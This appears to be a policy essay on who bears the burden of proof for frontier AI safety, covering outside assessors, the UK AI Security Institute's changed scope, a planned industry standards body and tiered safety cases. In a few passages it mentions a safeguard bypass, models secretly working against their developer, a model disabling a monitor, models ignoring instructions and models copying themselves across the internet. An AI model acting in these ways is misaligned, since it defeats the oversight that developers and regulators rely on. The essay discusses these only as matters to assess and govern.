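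A power that takes little effort to use is easy to misuse, and Anthropic has a recent reason to worry about this. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get approval before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. The government cited a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and said that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt almost all new releases. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. Outsiders couldn't judge whether it was justified, which is an argument for written reasons and quick court review, though not necessarily for requiring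 the government to win in court before it acts.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would put more of the burden on developers. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body, modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator, that would test frontier models before release. Leading AI companies would pay for it and independent technical experts would run it (Los Angeles Times, *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass it before going on sale in the United States (ITPro, *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*).

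Even then, a developer would have less to prove than in a full safety case. Its model would have to pass the tests the body had chosen, and could pass even if those tests missed a hazard. In a safety case, the developer also has to argue that the tests cover the right hazards. If the developer could release the model after 30 days without a clear result, inconclusive evidence would favour the developer after all.

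| Law or proposal | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer must disclose how it assesses catastrophic risk | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department must persuade a judge that the risk is imminent | The model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce must find that the risk is imminent | The model stays available unless the Secretary issues an order, which applies at once |
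| Hassabis's standards body, once mandatory | The model must pass the body's assessment | The model has not passed, so it stays off the American market |

Existing law allows a version of this dispute. Thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. The states must first persuade the court, but if they succeed, OpenAI would in practice have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it could resume testing.

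### Who judges the evidence

A burden of proof is only as demanding as the people who decide whether the evidence meets it. A judge or minister would rely heavily on outside assessors, because few officials can evaluate a frontier model themselves. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi describe their tasks:

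- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

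OpenAI says it will provide source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of models saved during training, and conversations with staff, depending on the task. This should allow a more thorough assessment than the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and another researcher spent six days on site for that investigation, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

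Apollo will test four claims that could form part of a safety case: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests don't bring it out, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim is the most important, because a lack of recorded attempts means little if a model could hide them.

Apollo's terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that a model once disabled a monitor, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something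 was missing, but they might not know how serious it was.

Critics compare these terms with Sam Altman's promise in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thinks conversations with staff matter because they reveal what an assessor has overlooked. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

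OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. A company has fair reasons to protect trade secrets and its employees' private messages. But an employee who knows about a fault may not want the company to know who mentioned it, and a rule that involves OpenAI in the conversation could discourage that employee from speaking.

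Wider access wouldn't fix the more basic problem that the developer chooses the assessors and can decline to invite them back. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any competent assessor has an 80 per cent chance of finding. If a regulator assigns one assessor, there is a 20 per cent chance that the flaw is missed. If the developer can hire three and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, assuming their mistakes are independent.

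Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". Anthropic's draft requires evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and lets AI companies pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, CNA reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi, objects that the draft doesn't require a government licence. He expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

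The US House of Representatives bill would require licences for the organisations that assess the largest developers, and the government could revoke the licence of any organisation that lost its independence from the industry. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time and read the unredacted report. These powers would make a favourable but careless report riskier for the assessor. A regulator could go further and choose the assessor, so that the developer would still pay for the work but couldn't pick whoever was most likely to miss a flaw.

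## How the chosen scope affects policy priorities

Someone first has to decide what the assessor should look for, no matter who picks the assessor. That decision can outlast any single safety case, because governments and companies build tests, teams and laws around it.

### How a list of harms becomes a policy

Suppose a government requires the chat model's developer to address only biological weapons and cyberattacks. Officials then need tests for those two dangers and people who can write them. Many of the tests draw on secret information, so the work is likely to go to an agency close to the security services. The rules will probably cover only the few developers whose models could help with such attacks. If a hospital's chatbot gives a wrong dose or an employer's hiring tool ranks women too low, the victims have to rely on existing medical or employment law.

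A government that had first focused on wrong drug doses and unfair rankings would have hired pharmacists and statisticians. It would probably have given the work to health and equality regulators, and its rules would have covered thousands of organisations that use AI as well as the few that train it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes the first steps of this process. The institute's autonomous systems team uses methods from nuclear power and aviation to map the ways that control of a model could fail. It then sketches safety cases to find gaps in the controls, and builds tests for the abilities that would let a model exploit those gaps. One result is a set of 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. If a harm never appears in a sketch, this process won't produce a test for it.

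After a few years, the government has good figures only on the dangers it chose to measure. Officials reviewing priorities then see plenty of evidence about cyberattacks and little about hiring, which can look like a reason to keep the original list. The list can still change, as it has at the Institute.

### What Britain's institute kept and dropped

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described plans for early tests in four areas: abilities that criminals or attackers could use, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy, psychological harm and damage to democracy. The Institute was not a regulator and had no authority over the release of AI systems.

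In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

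| Subject | Plan of 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | Kept |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept |
| Manipulation and psychological harm | Included | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named, though cybercrime was | Added |
| Changes in the labour market | Not among the four test areas | Added, as a threat to economic stability |
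| Privacy | Included | Not among the six research areas |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped |

Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of early tests. But the plan only describes intended tests, and the Institute may have tested little for bias before 2025.

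In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies, and through its work on AI assurance. These don't fully substitute for work on bias at the AI Security Institute, whose 2026 *Research Engineer* job advert mentions access to several frontier models before their release. A team that funds remedies for bias doesn't necessarily have such access, so it may find a fault only after employers have started using the model.

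Critics immediately objected to the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

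The change was smaller than the new name suggests, though. The job advert is for a Societal Impacts team that studies psychological wellbeing and trust in information as well as crime, and it welcomes economists, criminologists and political scientists. The new scope excludes bias but still includes psychological harm. It is hard to see a principle behind this, since a hiring tool's effect on women's chances is easier to test than a chatbot's effect on its users' state of mind.

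Labour displacement entered the scope through the research agenda, which lists changes in the labour market as a threat to economic stability. The Institute plans to track how organisations use AI and to inform policymakers about the risks. This approach suits labour displacement because no test of a single model can predict it.

The Institute's remit also depends on developers' consent. Mondaq reports that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model. Even a harm the Institute ranks highest can go untested if the developer refuses.

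### A parliamentary committee asks for a wider law

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group from both Houses, began with a different list of harms. Its report of 14 September 2026 concentrates on discrimination, privacy, and people's ability to challenge decisions that AI has influenced, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the report also covers a danger the Institute studies, models that ignore or override instructions, and cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as evidence.

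The main complaint in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* is that responsibility falls on the users of AI rather than its designers, because British laws apply to AI mainly when somebody uses it. Regulators can't test a system before release or stop the release. With the biased hiring tool, a rejected applicant could bring a claim against the employer, which probably can't retrain the model. The developer could retrain it but has no clear duty to do so.

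ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wants an AI act for all sectors and a single statutory body to enforce it. Developers, suppliers and users would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, and their duties would depend on their place in the supply chain and the seriousness of the risk. Parliament would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, after a public consultation on the details.

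These policy choices follow from the list of harms. Discrimination happens in hiring, lending and policing, so the law has to cover every sector. The people affected often don't know that AI was involved, so the law also has to require disclosure to them, though this would not help stop a biological attack.

Not everybody who gave evidence thought new powers were necessary. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee it did not find the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn in *AI & Human Rights* that one body for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge to understand how hospitals and law firms use AI. That is a fair objection to replacing the existing regulators, but it has less force if the new body tests the underlying models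 and leaves their use in hospitals to people with that specialist knowledge.

The UK government was due to reply by 14 November. It has been promising an AI bill for some time, but a witness at a parliamentary hearing expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT, because ministers had described its subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's". According to Mondaq, the bill may cover more than the frontier safety issues that OpenAI and Anthropic have stressed.

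### The standards body that three developers plan

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working together on standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from anonymous sources cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which reported that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by early 2027, without government oversight.

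The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives a fuller summary of that report. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The third task, turning the companies' existing promises into standards, matters most for scope. Those promises are mainly about catastrophic risks, so the standards will tend to have the same limits. The reported remit does not mention discrimination, privacy or jobs. The people being discussed as scientific advisers fit this focus on catastrophic risks. They include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the companies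 had not yet approached everyone on their list.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the American government centre already does some testing, but that people in the industry doubt it has the expertise and money to test increasingly complex models. The plan follows the example of FINRA, the American self-regulator for brokers, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without such powers, a developer that failed an audit could carry on much as before.

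SAFA would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round but could come under the standards if their models become capable enough. Under SAFA, three competitors would have a large part in deciding when a fourth must follow their rules, whereas a statute such as SB 53 sets its thresholds in public.

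### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other harms

People who work on discrimination and privacy often complain that warnings about extinction distract from harms already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025).

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried participants were about different risks.

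Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. People in all groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Concern about immediate harms started high enough to fall substantially, and a sample of this size should have revealed such a drop.

The experiments tested how a few headlines affected people's answers soon afterwards. Years of coverage could work differently, perhaps by changing which stories editors choose to print. An independent replication over several months would test that better.

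A more important limit is that people can become more afraid of biological weapons and remain just as afraid of losing their jobs, whereas money, staff and parliamentary time have to be divided between subjects. Unless its budget grows, an institute with 100 researchers can assign 20 of them to a new subject only by taking them off an old one. Parliament has a limited number of days for debating bills. A minister who had read the same headlines as the participants could cut the budget for work on bias even if the participants' own views stayed exactly the same.

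There is little direct evidence of how scope affects budgets and legislative time. The AI Security Institute describes itself as the best-funded team of its kind in the world and offers salaries of up to £145,000. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that British regulators told the Joint Committee in February 2026 that they needed more money to deal with the human rights harms of AI. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. This contrast fits the complaint that a focus on extinction draws money away from other harms, but the regulators might be short of money even without that focus.

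The renaming of the Institute also fits the complaint only partly. The government dropped bias from the Institute's work, but it promoted other subjects, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have many victims. Its stated reasons were national security, crime and economic growth. Loss of control was within the Institute's scope both before and after the change. The British case therefore shows that a change of scope can remove a present harm from an agency's work, but it doesn't show that fear of catastrophe was the cause.

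The Joint Committee found enough legislative time to examine both discrimination and loss of control in one inquiry. International agreements seem more selective. In November 2026, Canada joined a France-led declaration that promises early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. That promise would not cover a series of suicides linked to a chatbot. But the declaration is voluntary, so it has taken up little of any parliament's time, and its signatories might not have agreed on anything wider.

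The opposite worry is that a broad definition of safety draws attention away from catastrophe. Albergotti reported in 2024 that some people in the industry feared that arguments about diversity and content moderation would make safety a partisan issue and weaken support for work on biological weapons. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, replied that several of the broader concerns, including fraud against older people and harm to young people's mental health, had support from both parties. She also thought the narrow definition was the newer one. Neither side gave figures for how money or time had shifted.

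### Whether large developers gain from a narrow scope

Another explanation for narrow rules is that large developers want them. In one version of this argument, developers prefer rules about catastrophes because they leave everyday business alone. A law against helping people make nerve gas would lose a company few customers, while a law on biased hiring tools or job losses could affect much of what it sells. In the other version, developers instead welcome demanding rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

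Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, had the second version in mind. Mondaq reports that in September 2026 he said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for a narrow exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

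Some facts support the suspicion. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block models only over catastrophic risks, and SAFA's founders would help decide which of their competitors need an assessment. 李 reports concern in the industry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards.

The usual reply is that narrow rules can exempt small firms by applying only above a certain size. A hypothetical safety case that costs $5 million a year to write and maintain would take 25 per cent of the revenue of a company with $20 million a year, but only 0.01 per cent for a company with $50 billion. If the rule applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, as SB 53's main duties do, no company that has to comply would spend more than 1 per cent of its revenue on the safety case.

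A revenue threshold answers the complaint about cost well, as long as it stays in place, but it doesn't answer the complaint that narrow rules don't address ordinary harms. It would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model. A threshold based on what the model can do would cover that company but could impose the full $5 million on it. A government could reduce this problem by paying for small developers' tests or running the tests itself.

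Large companies also disagree about regulation. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed a draft White House order on a public-private regulator, according to 李, and the plan stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had initially wanted a body with federal oversight. Supporters and opponents of regulation both have money at stake, so a company's interests can't settle whether its proposal is good.

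It makes more sense to judge each rule by its terms. Requiring every large developer to accept outside testing seems hard to explain as an attempt to keep out competitors, because it burdens the companies that support it. Incumbents could much more easily abuse a rule that lets them define who counts as a frontier developer, but a government can avoid this by setting the definition itself. thezvi makes a related point that companies have no antitrust problem when they agree to do something because a law or a lawsuit requires it.

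### Three ways to divide the work

A government that wants safety cases for frontier AI could require a single broad case, or a narrow case with separate laws for everything else. It could also require a case that covers many harms, with more evidence about the severe ones.

| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One broad safety case | One document shows how harms and safeguards affect each other | Costly to write and review; some claims may be impossible to support |
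| Narrow catastrophic case, separate regimes for other harms | Specialists can examine a few dangers closely | Harms that no other regime covers, or that another regime covers only on paper |
| Tiers of evidence that rise with severity | Effort goes where mistakes cost most, and smaller harms stay on record | Disputes about which tier a harm belongs in |

The broad case would make the chat model's developer address wrong doses, hiring bias, privacy and biological weapons together. This helps when a safeguard against one harm causes another. For example, a monitor that reads every conversation to catch people planning attacks also reads users' medical questions, and a reviewer who sees both issues can ask whether the developer could store less. But the reviewer would need to understand virology, employment law and data protection. A developer could also fill hundreds of pages with well-tested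 claims about minor harms, which would make a weak argument about weapons harder to notice. If the case had to cover job losses across an occupation, no developer could honestly complete it.

The narrow case avoids these problems by leaving most harms to other regimes. It suits Albergotti's view that no single agency can attend to every effect of AI. The UK government took a similar approach when it moved bias out of the Institute's remit. This design works well only if the other regimes have enough money and the necessary powers. In Britain, the Joint Committee found gaps in those powers, and the regulators reported a lack of money. A government that chooses this design should therefore name the body responsible for each excluded harm and check that that body can get information from the developer, because otherwise some harms may go unregulated.

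Sorting harms into tiers makes it possible to cover more of them without requiring the same proof for each. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, proposes tiers based on urgency as well as severity. It prioritizes a quick response to harms that are frequent and spread fast. Where effects build up slowly, as in employment and education, it recommends monitoring and early adjustment. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for dangerous-capability tests, red-teaming and capability thresholds before release, along with a way to shut the system down.

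Demands that rise with the severity of harm also fit decision theory, because a larger possible loss justifies a restriction at a lower probability of harm. But stricter demands require more testing. If regulators allowed a safeguard to fail in 1 attempt in 10 for a minor harm, the developer could show that it met this limit with about 30 independent attempts and no failures, by the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 1,000 for a severe harm would take about 3,000 attempts.

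For the chat model, the lowest tier might require the developer to sample answers about medicines and publish the error rate. A higher tier would require outside testers to try to break the safeguards against biological misuse, and an independent reviewer to examine the whole argument. For effects on jobs, the developer would report which tasks customers hand over to the model but would not have to predict employment.

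The main difficulty is that someone must assign a harm to a tier before most of the evidence exists, and a developer has a reason to argue for a low one. Persuasion could be a nuisance or a threat to elections, depending on its scale. The tiers should therefore reflect total expected harm rather than the size of a single incident. Otherwise, 60 suicides in a year could rank below one costly data breach. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend regular reassessment, which would let a regulator move a harm to a higher tier when new evidence arrives.

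Tiers also need institutions that many countries don't yet have. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without those reports, a regulator would rarely learn that a harm was in the wrong tier.

Of the three designs, tiers seem the best fit for general-purpose models, because the same model can recommend a wrong drug dose and help with an attack. A government with strong sector regulators could get much the same result from a narrow case if those regulators can require developers to fix the underlying model. Without such regulators, a narrow case would rely on developers to address the smaller harms voluntarily.
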